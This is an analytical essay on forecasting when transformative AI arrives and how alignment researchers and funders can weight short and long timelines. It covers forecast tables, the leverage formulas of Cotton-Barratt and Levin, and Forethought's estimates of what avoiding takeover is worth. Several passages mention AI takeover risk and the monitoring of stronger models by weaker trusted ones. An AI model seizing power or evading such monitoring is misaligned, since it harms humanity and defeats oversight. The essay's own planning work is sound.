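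Those methods agree partly because they share evidence, and METR had serious reservations about that evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, the earlier growth may have been unusually slow, and the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most useful, which Anthropic removed. METR also regarded employees' estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence, and one of AI Futures Project's methods extrapolates such self-reports. Mowshowitz thinks the update goes in the right direction but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%.

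The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is at the other end of the range, with a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares this forecast with others. It also examines the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so it is hard to see how anyone will score the prediction.

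At the start of 2026, forecasters on the public platform Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). These forecasts are older than most of the evidence above.

AI companies mix forecasts with goals. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment is a goal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a usable forecast of about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January that AGI would probably come within a few years, possibly by 2027, according to TechBullion. More recent statements are about how much AI is speeding up work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late October that he expected AI to accelerate the company's work further over the next 12 months, according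 to *2027*, a post in a personal newsletter. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers replace the best human ones | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
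| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, in Lee | April–May 2026 | AI beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at limited cost | Median 2050 |
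| Metaculus, in TechBullion | Early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |

Averaging the dates in the last column would be a mistake. The midpoint between 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and 2050 for the panel's AGI is about 2038, which coincides with Ord's median but is not a meaningful forecast, because the two dates are for different events. Both forecasts could in principle be right, with AI taking over AI research long before it can do most other jobs cheaply. But the different definitions don't explain the whole gap, since AI Futures Project expects AI to broadly surpass human experts soon after it automates AI research, and the panel evidently doesn't.

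Averaging also hides disagreement about the interval between events. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster said their date was earlier than Eli Lifland's for automated coding and later than his for AI that dominates top experts. The average of the forecaster's two dates could match the average of Lifland's, even though the forecaster expects a research group to have longer to use automated coders before much more capable AI exists.

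### How the dates moved in 2025 and 2026

AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. AI 2027 appeared in early 2025 with dates close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By December 2025 the group had a new model with later dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's central estimates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in AI 2027, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

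The dates then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in August, but they were more confident because they had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. After METR's report, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

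Other forecasters' estimates did not change in the same way. Ord's median was the same in July as in March. He also observes that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution moved later, while that of Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines, moved earlier. The two were reacting to much the same events but had started from very different expectations. A planner who followed only one of them would have been wrong about which way the other's forecast moved.

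In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that forecasters may become less certain when AI seems to be coming later, because they have to spread the probability over more years and because computing power and staff will probably grow more slowly further ahead. A later median therefore doesn't rule out the early dates. A planner should ask how much probability each period has gained or lost, which a median alone cannot show.

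### Building a distribution over four periods

A small group can use four periods that roughly match US presidential terms instead of a forecast for every year: up to the end of 2028, 2029–32, 2033–36, and 2037 onwards. Forethought's short scenario falls in the first period, its medium scenario in 2033–36, and its long one in the last. The group then chooses a single event and converts each forecast into a forecast of that event. The example below uses the arrival of AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. Each conversion in it involves a judgement that another planner could reasonably make differently.

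Ord's forecast needs no conversion because his transformative AI is meant to be that capable. Linear interpolation between his percentiles gives about 10% for the first period, 17% for the second, 16% for the third and 57% for the last.

The closest event in AI Futures Project's forecast is AI that dominates top experts. The middle of the forecast's range is a 50% chance that this happens before 2028. The group could raise that figure to include 2028 itself and lower it for the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which the forecast leaves out. If these adjustments roughly cancel, the first period gets 50%. The group can divide the other 50% among the three later periods in the same proportions as Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which gives 24%, 9% and 17%.

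Alexander's event is easier to reach, since AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs might not be able to take over. If the group assumes that AI that could take over comes a year later, his forecast becomes 25%, 14%, 13% and 48%.

| Source, after conversion | To end of 2028 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | 2037 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 50% | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Ord | 10% | 17% | 16% | 57% |
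| Alexander | 25% | 14% | 13% | 48% |
| Equal mixture | 28% | 18% | 13% | 41% |

The last row gives the average probability in each column. Ord suggests mixing experts' distributions this way, and it preserves their disagreement, which an average of dates would lose. After conversion, the three medians are roughly 2028, 2038 and 2035, and their average is about 2034. That year falls in the period with the lowest probability in the mixture.

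Equal weights are only a starting point. If the group gives AI Futures Project double weight because it trusts the new evidence from Anthropic, the first period rises to 34% and the last falls to 35%, a smaller change than November's headlines might suggest. The table omits the Forecasting Research Institute's panel because a single median isn't enough to fill four columns, but a planner who respects the panel's judgement should move some probability to the last period. The table also doesn't show where extra work would do the most good. Leverage and decision importance are applied later as separate weights, so a planner who also raised the probability of early dates because they are important would count that importance twice.

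With these figures, there is a 72% chance that AI arrives after the group finishes the deception tool in late 2028. Allowing a year for adoption lowers that chance to about 67%. The chance that AI arrives after the theory programme finishes in late 2036 is 41%. Using only the AI Futures Project's row would give 50% for the tool and 17% for the theory programme.

### Does a wide distribution excuse indecision?

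An alignment group that is uncertain about timelines has to take every credible date seriously. Ord accepts that people will misuse forecasts that give some probability to every decade to justify any project, or none, but he thinks they are misreading the uncertainty. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also find that outcome credible. Being uncertain requires the mayor to consider both outcomes, and so to prepare for an eruption that will probably not come.

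Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. Few individual projects could avoid both problems, but a portfolio might. The critic still has a point when a distribution is only a general feeling of uncertainty, because a group can use that feeling to justify whatever it already wanted to do. Writing down the four percentages before discussing any project makes this harder.

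Waiting for clearer dates could leave a group with too little time to act. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only hurried and blunt responses will remain. New evidence arrives before then, as METR's report shows, and a group should use it. But Lifland's median moved about three years closer within three months, so a group that had postponed a two-year project until the forecasts improved would have learned in November that it might no longer have two years.

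## Deciding how much each timeline should count

To decide how much a period should count, a group multiplies its probability by its leverage, the good that extra work would do if AI arrived then:

weight = probability × leverage

Only relative leverage matters, so the group can set leverage to 1 in one period and compare the others with it. Suppose the group thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that it arrives later, and believes that a year of its work would do four times as much good in the early case. The weights are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the two cases should count equally. If the work would do only twice as much good in the early case, that case would count half as much as the late one.

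The people who disagree most about timelines planning mostly accept this rule. They disagree about leverage, which nobody can observe directly.

### How neglect raises the value of early work

Cotton-Barratt expressed his argument about neglected early scenarios as a formula, starting from the fact that nobody knows how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe.

Suppose the answer lies somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold step in this range is equally likely to contain it. An essay from the Global Priorities Project, where Cotton-Barratt also worked, suggests treating problems of unknown difficulty in roughly this way. The chance that the field has solved the problem after x researcher-years is then

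log₁₀(x / 100) / 3,

which is one third at 1,000 researcher-years and two thirds at 10,000. The 9,000 researcher-years between those totals add only as much as the 900 before them. Because the slope of a logarithm is proportional to 1/x, one more researcher-year adds about one chance in 7,000 when the total is 1,000, and about one in 70,000 when the total is 10,000. Extra work is therefore worth ten times as much in a world where the total is ten times smaller.

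Cotton-Barratt applies this to two versions of the AI safety problem. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives "soon" (within 20 years of 2015), and in L it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value v of a little extra work on either version is p, the probability that people will face it, times m, the chance that the extra work solves it. He takes m to be proportional to n/r, where n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the relevant work that the problem will receive before people need a solution. Dividing one value by the other gives

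v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

L is the numerator in the last ratio because more total work makes each further unit less valuable. Cotton-Barratt collected eight estimates of the probabilities and five of each of the other ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | The probability of early arrival with that of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
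| n(S)/n(L) | The relevance of today's work in the early case with its relevance in the late case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | The total work the problem receives in the late case with the total in the early case | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | The work already done by 2015 on the late case with that on the early case | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. So an extra year of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as one on the late case, even though early arrival was unlikely.

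This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a second model at the opposite extreme, which uses the last row of the table. In this growth model, work on each problem attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same chance of success whether AI arrives in 10 years or 50, so the arrival date drops out. The only advantage left to a neglected problem is that one unit of work is a larger percentage of what people have already done, h. The ratio becomes

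v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. A project that mainly produces a result, such as the deception tool, is closer to the direct model. The growth model better fits a training programme that brings researchers into the field. But it assumes that work on the early problem attracts nobody to the late one. It also assumes that growth never levels off, which he thought favoured the late case too much.

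### How far the answer moves

The estimates that went into the formula varied so much that the medians give a false sense of precision. Multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153. Work on the early case could therefore be worth anywhere from about an eighth as much as work on the late case to 153 times as much. The growth model gives a range of 0.17 to 17. Perhaps no single respondent gave all the lowest or all the highest answers, but Cotton-Barratt found that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse a definite preference. He concluded only that both cases deserved attention and, tentatively, that the field should do more for the early one.

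The result depends as much on the assumption of logarithmic returns as on the estimates. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work, the value of one more unit would fall as 1/√x, and a tenfold difference in total work would make extra work only about 3.2 times as valuable. The direct model would then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, which favours neither case. Returns might also diminish faster than the logarithm implies. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum essay on the returns to thinking, describes how this could happen if some lines of inquiry are thousands of times more promising than others and researchers can tell which. They would then pursue the best first and leave little of value for later researchers, which would favour the early case even more strongly.

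A third possibility, which the Global Priorities Project essay also considers, is especially relevant to alignment groups. A task may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes, for example, 1,000 researcher-years. Nobody can succeed with less than that, so the logarithmic model doesn't apply below that amount. If AI arrives when the field has done only 500 researcher-years of work, one more researcher-year achieves nothing, however neglected the problem is. The same can happen with research that needs many steps done in sequence, because a neglected early scenario may be too short to complete them. The formula therefore favors early arrival only for work that could finish in time.

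If r is uncertain, the group should average 1/r rather than r, because the value of extra work depends on 1/r. Suppose the late case is equally likely to receive five or 50 times as much work as the early one. The average of r is 27.5, but averaging one fifth and one fiftieth and then inverting the result gives about 9. A small chance that the late problem will still be neglected therefore raises the value of working on it a good deal.

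Cotton-Barratt's result of 3.3 does not apply to today's short scenario, since his "soon" ran until 2035. The probabilities have also changed. In the equal mixture of forecasts from the previous section, AI has a 59% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and a 41% chance of arriving later, a ratio of 1.4. Replacing 0.22 with that ratio would raise the direct model's answer from 3.3 to about 22. But his respondents estimated the other terms when hardly anyone was working on AI that might arrive soon, and many people are now, so r(L)/r(S) has probably changed too. The formula is still useful, but a planner needs new estimates for its terms.

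### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, told Ord in a comment that most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He considered these probabilities high enough that the choice should depend on where work has more leverage. He thought it has more under short timelines, partly because they are neglected.

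He also thinks it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. A group preparing for 2028 can name the companies that will probably build the AI and guess roughly how they will train it, whereas a group preparing for 2045 may have to write for an unknown developer using an unknown method. Cotton-Barratt accounts for the same consideration with the ratio n(S)/n(L), which one of his respondents put at 3 and another at 0.5.

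Another of Greenblatt's reasons is psychological. He expects that reasoning about events as close and concrete, which he calls operating in "near mode", will reduce bias and bring other benefits. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt considered how psychology affects people's choice between the two cases. He thought a liking for the close and concrete might draw them to early scenarios, but suspected that the fear of looking silly was stronger. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance of happening soon will look foolish in 99 cases out of 100. That fear should be much weaker when the chance is 25%.

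The most debatable reason is that short timelines are more dangerous, and that most kinds of work reduce risk more when the danger is greater. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 50% if AI arrives soon and 10% if it arrives late, and a project removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. It then removes five percentage points in the first case and one in the second. But the early risk may be higher because nobody has time to adopt new methods. If so, the same project might remove only a hundredth of the early risk, or half a point, which is less than it would remove in the late case. Greenblatt acknowledges that this reason depends on his views about the level of risk and which interventions work best.

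His conclusion applies to most of the available labour, weighted by quality, but not to every person. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to keep much of its value if AI comes late, which is a separate question from leverage. The objection he finds most persuasive is that much of the field's work should aim to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. If both claims were true, his advice would be wrong for many people. He disagrees with both but is very uncertain.

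### Decision importance and Levin's weights

Trevor Levin put numbers on Greenblatt's argument in *Timelines to what?* (2026), published in Multiplier, the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He also thinks planners should apply the weights to when the most important decisions about AI will happen, instead of when AI will reach some capability.

Decision importance is the share of all consequential decisions about AI that fall in a given period. People have probably made some of these decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after people develop AI that could cause human extinction, and if humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities. The distribution of decision importance can therefore be much later than a capabilities forecast. Greenblatt's forecast, on which Levin largely relies, gives an even chance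 that AI research is fully automated by March 2031. But in a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a distribution that puts roughly 40% of decision importance after 2036.

Levin multiplied each period's decision importance by a leverage figure, with leverage for 2029–36 set to 1, and then scaled the products to add up to 100%.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
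| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Weight | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The adjustment gives the years before 2029 the largest share instead of the smallest, and the years after 2036 the smallest instead of the largest.

Levin says the multipliers are "quite possibly" totally wrong. He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey, and calls this a crude reuse. He defends them on the grounds that the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as those for smaller ones. The years before 2029 get 44% under his multipliers, but would get 32% with multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2, and 59% with 5, 1, 1 and 1/5.

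Levin's main example shows when this uncertainty matters. Someone can study for a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, or start work immediately. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year through 2036 and make no difference afterward. If they assume that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. With weights based on decision importance alone, the student gives up the 15% of the total weight that falls before 2029 and gains 0.4 × 45%, or 18%, from the next eight years, so the degree is the better choice. With Levin's final weights, the student gives up 44% and gains about 17%, so the degree is clearly the worse choice.

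This would still happen with an early multiplier well below 3. The two options are equal at a multiplier of 1.2 (15 × 1.2 = 18), so someone who is sure that early work has at least 1.5 times the leverage of later work can decide against the degree without knowing the exact figure. Levin thinks research aimed at late arrival is in a worse position than the degree. A graduate can still use the degree if AI takes longer than expected, but the research has both disadvantages he describes: many other people will have time to take up the problem, and the researchers have to guess what AI development will look like.

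An alignment group should be cautious about adopting the first row of his table. Many decisions after 2036 will be about how to use AI that people already control, and a tool for finding deception won't improve most of them. The group should count only the decisions its research could inform, which would probably move the distribution earlier. The rows also measure slightly different things, since decision importance is assigned to calendar periods, while Levin's multipliers apply to worlds in which AI arrives in those periods. A decision in 2028 about how companies test their models could matter a great deal in a world where AI arrives in 2034, and it is unclear whether its multiplier should be 3 or 1.

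A group that prefers to use arrival dates can apply the same multipliers to its own distribution. The equal mixture from the previous section (28%, 18%, 13% and 41%) becomes 65%, 14%, 10% and 11%. Ord's forecast alone would give the first period 37%, and AI Futures Project's would give it 80%, so the choice of forecaster still matters a great deal after the adjustment for leverage. A group that combined a very early forecast with a threefold multiplier would be planning almost entirely for the next two years.

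### A weight for the next researcher

Weights that include neglect describe the value of one more researcher, not the best division of the whole field. If returns are logarithmic, the field does best when total work on each scenario is proportional to its probability, or to its probability times any leverage that doesn't come from neglect, because no researcher could then do more good by moving. Ord applies the same reasoning in a forum comment about research that later AI systems might make redundant. A topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much total work as an equally important topic without that risk.

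Suppose early arrival has a probability of 30% but will receive only 10% of all the work. One more unit of work is then worth 0.3/0.1 = 3 in the early case and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.8, in the late case, which makes early work nearly four times as valuable. If researchers shift to early work until it has 30% of the total, this advantage disappears. If they keep shifting until it has 60%, one more unit of late work becomes three and a half times as valuable as one more unit of early work.

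How neglected the early scenarios are now therefore matters, and people disagree about it. In the January 2026 forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, Ord wrote that the effective altruism community's hedging against early AI was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". Levin was not calling for a large shift towards early scenarios either, because he was not sure that the AI safety field's division of effort was far from what his weights implied. But each scenario's share of effort in this calculation has to include future work, and only the late scenario will receive any after 2028. A field that spends most of its effort on the early scenario today may still end up doing far more work on the late one. So Ord could be right about what researchers are doing now, and Greenblatt could still be right that the early scenario will have received less work by the time it matters.

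### Forethought's reply

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill accept that short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous, but argue that people who consider only these points overlook several things that make longer timelines more valuable.

One consideration is that resources grow. Money can earn returns, researchers can train other researchers, and earlier findings can guide later research. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Resources can also shrink. Of the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021, $16.5 billion came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the next year. Taylor and MacAskill include the risks of collapse, drifting values and lost interest, and say a planner can allow for them by assuming a lower growth rate.

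If AI research is automated in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, people will also have eight to 18 more years to improve their understanding through progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions, perhaps with help from AI at about today's level. If a slower takeoff also made AI labour available, a funder could run as many equally skilled AI researchers as it could afford, without searching for them.

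But many of these advantages also help everyone else. Governments and other donors will have had longer to notice the risk, so the world is more likely to deal with it without the group's help. Taylor and MacAskill also expect the overall risk of takeover to be lower on longer timelines, which leaves less risk to reduce. They think the possible reduction in risk is probably larger on short timelines.

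### What avoiding a takeover is worth

Their more original point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more in some scenarios than in others. If humanity avoids a takeover in 2027 but a small clique then seizes power, the prevention has achieved less than it would have in a world that went on to flourish. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, gives the formula. P is the probability of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale from 0 (a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The letter b marks what happens by default and x what happens if people make the best use of their resources. On a given timeline, the gain is

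(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

Impact has two parts. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk times K_b, the value of the future that people save. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future times the probability of reaching it. Most alignment research aims at takeover impact, so its leverage depends on both K_b and how much risk it removes.

To estimate K_b, Taylor and MacAskill each gave probabilities for four conditions they think a near-best future needs. Each probability assumes that no takeover has happened and that the conditions above it hold. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Good-enough values are those from which people would reach the best values if they reflected well. The last condition fails if, for example, people fix their values too early, or if those with good values cannot make fair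 bargains with everyone else.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good-enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
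| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

By Taylor's published figures, avoiding a takeover in the 2035 scenario is 1.29 times as valuable as avoiding one in the 2027 scenario (0.27/0.21). By MacAskill's, it is 1.54 times as valuable (0.068/0.044). Reducing the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

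Two of the published products do not match the rows above them. For 2045, Taylor's figures multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, and MacAskill's to 0.042, not 0.043. Forethought reports that 2035 is worth 58–93% more than 2045, but the corrected range is about 62–75%, mostly because of the change to Taylor's result. Both still rank 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 third, with 2045 slightly behind 2027 for MacAskill and about 25% behind for Taylor.

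Concern about China explains much of the fall after 2035. Taylor thinks the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage rises from 10% in the short scenario to 30% and then 50%, and that this would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If the United States gains the advantage instead, she puts the chance of a coup at 22% in the short scenario, falling to 10% and then 7% as takeoff slows and the world becomes better prepared. With an 85% chance of an American advantage in 2027, the chance of extreme concentration is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which matches her 76% in the table. Someone who thinks power would be no more concentrated under Chinese than American leadership should expect a much smaller fall.

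The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes mainly from the conditions that are hardest to judge. On the first two rows together, 2035 is only 4% better than 2027 by Taylor's figures and 6% better by MacAskill's, compared with 25% and 47% on the last two. Taylor calls her figures for three of the four rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure of the last row. They also started out expecting the longest timelines to have the best futures, and they say they could have ranked the short scenario first if they had made their estimates on a different day. They consider the conceptual point more important than the numbers, which seems right. A planner should include a term for the value of the future, but has little reason to set it far from 1.

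### Different weights for researchers, funders and others

Forethought advises researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once to concentrate on short timelines, because they can plausibly remove enough extra risk to outweigh the better future in scenarios around 2035. It advises funders to give those later scenarios more attention, because nobody can train staff or start large projects quickly enough to spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027.

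The same distribution can therefore produce different plans. The example below uses the equal mixture's probabilities, 28% for the period up to the end of 2028 and 13% for 2033–36. It also uses the recomputed ratio from Taylor's estimates, by which avoiding takeover is worth about 1.31 times as much in the later period. The reductions in risk are invented.

| | Risk removed if AI arrives by end of 2028 | Risk removed if AI arrives in 2033–36 | Early weight | Later weight |
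|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher | 2 units | 1 unit | 0.28 × 2 = 0.56 | 0.13 × 1 × 1.31 = 0.17 |
| Funder | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.28 × 1 = 0.28 | 0.13 × 2 × 1.31 = 0.34 |

The researcher should give the early period more than three times as much weight as the later one. The funder should give the later period slightly more weight than the early one, although it is less than half as likely. An organisation that both employs researchers and awards grants may need two sets of weights.

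The answer differs again for people who try to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate. Their work only matters if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid one on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and society will know more. A slower takeoff also makes it easier to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. They recognise one good reason to expect the opposite. AI that arrives soon is more likely to be trained as today's models are, on human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and may be safer.

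Forethought is unsure whether people working to improve the future could achieve more or less if AI comes late. Knowledge and resources would have grown, but the AI safety community's influence would probably have fallen. Many of its members work in or with today's leading companies. They would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project, and harder still if the leading project were in China. Forethought tentatively recommends focusing this work on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045, because the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher in them.

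Forethought and Greenblatt give nearly the same advice to an experienced alignment researcher, although the note's title suggests a wider disagreement. They differ about work that isn't aimed at preventing a takeover, which is also where Greenblatt was most open to persuasion. Levin's multiplier of 1/3 for the years after 2036 likewise applies only to some kinds of work. Someone who accepted Forethought's advice on trajectory impact would want a multiplier above 1 for that period.

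### Which inputs decide the answer

Better information would help most where the estimates vary most. Among Cotton-Barratt's respondents, the highest answer was 21 times the lowest for the total amount of future work, ten times for the probabilities and six times for relevance. The value of avoiding a takeover, which takes up most of Forethought's appendix, differs by less than a factor of two between any two scenarios on either author's estimates. That difference can decide a close case but cannot outweigh a tenfold difference in how neglected the scenarios are.

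Future work is also one of the easier inputs to measure, because someone can count alignment researchers and spending each year and see how quickly they grow. If the total keeps growing steadily, ten years would multiply it by about 2.6 at 10% a year and by 9.3 at 25%. Those rates are the ends of Forethought's range for the effective altruism community, so they are only a rough guide to alignment research. The higher figure is close to Levin's ratio of nine between the years before 2029 and those after 2036. At 10% growth, a ratio of about three would fit better, and the late period would deserve considerably more weight than he gives it. A count of today's alignment researchers would still leave out companies and governments that take up the problem later, which would push the ratio up again.

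AI labour makes the count less reliable. If AI systems eventually do most alignment research, the total work in the late scenario could be hundreds of times the total in the early one. That would greatly reduce the leverage of a human researcher working today on a problem that AI will later take over. Funders could benefit, because money they save until then could pay for the computing time. Researchers and funders both have to judge how long AI labour will be both useful and controllable, and nobody has observed such a period yet.

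A group could partly measure relevance by sampling alignment papers from 2016 and 2021 and counting how many from each year developers use in 2026. The difference would show how quickly specific research has gone out of date, which n(S)/n(L) is meant to measure. This would be better evidence than five people's guesses, although it would cover only one decade, in which language models replaced most of what came before, and the field might change more slowly in another.

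The relation between work and success can't be checked this way, because nobody will know how difficult the problem was until someone solves it, so the group has to try more than one curve. Before it spends time on a better estimate, it should also find the multiplier at which its decision would change, as in the master's degree example. If the decision changes at 1.2 and every plausible curve gives more than 2, the group doesn't need a better estimate. If it changes at 3, the group is relying on a number that Levin took from a survey about something else.

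## Estimating what a project is worth if AI comes earlier or later

Once a group has weighted the possible arrival dates for AI, it has to estimate what each project would achieve if AI arrived on each date. That depends partly on when people do the work. Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project describes five effects that make an hour of work more valuable at some times than at others. Only nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will be useful, is a reason to wait.

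### Five effects of timing

Ord uses the term nearsightedness for our tendency to see distant problems less clearly than close ones. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that the danger lay in another part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. An alignment group that designs an oversight method in 2026 for the systems of 2040 takes the same risk. It would have a much clearer idea of what to work on in 2038, though that doesn't mean it should do nothing until then. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same effect as a reason to work on near-term risks, which are clear enough to target.

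Course setting is work that changes what people do afterwards. It is worth more early, because a group heading in the wrong direction wastes effort every month it continues. For example, the group building the deception tool could first spend a few weeks asking testing teams what they would use. Ord gives the example of a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists.

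Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Ord includes political influence and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. Self-improvement also favours early work, since a team that automates its routine experiments in 2027 instead of 2029 gets two more years of faster research.

Labour can also produce more labour later, an effect Ord calls growth. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can be faster, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours later. In alignment, a training programme has this effect if some of its graduates train others. Growth slows once the people most likely to join have joined, and a movement that expands too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.

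Serial depth favours an early start because some steps have to wait for others. For example, to develop a theory of which goals training produces, researchers might have to define what a goal is, then prove results for very simple networks, and only then extend those results to realistic ones.

Ord concluded that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come early, and most specific research later. He thought it plausible that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value, a gain about as large as the loss he expected from doing specific research too soon. General-purpose resources such as money and influence are also good early investments, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing, or keeps a young movement from becoming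 too abstract. Such research is useful mainly for its effect on later work.

### Ord's advice with less time

Growth loses most of its advantage if only a few years are left, instead of the 25 to 35 that Ord assumed in 2014. At 25% a year, the top of Forethought's range for the effective altruism community, an hour of effort grows to a hundred hours in about 21 years. At 10% a year, this takes about 48 years. In two years, an hour grows to only about 1.6 hours, even at the 25% rate.

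Nearsightedness also matters less. A researcher preparing for 2028 can already study models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, so postponing specific research gains little. Serial depth becomes a limit instead of a reason to start early, because a sequence of steps that takes ten years can't be finished in two.

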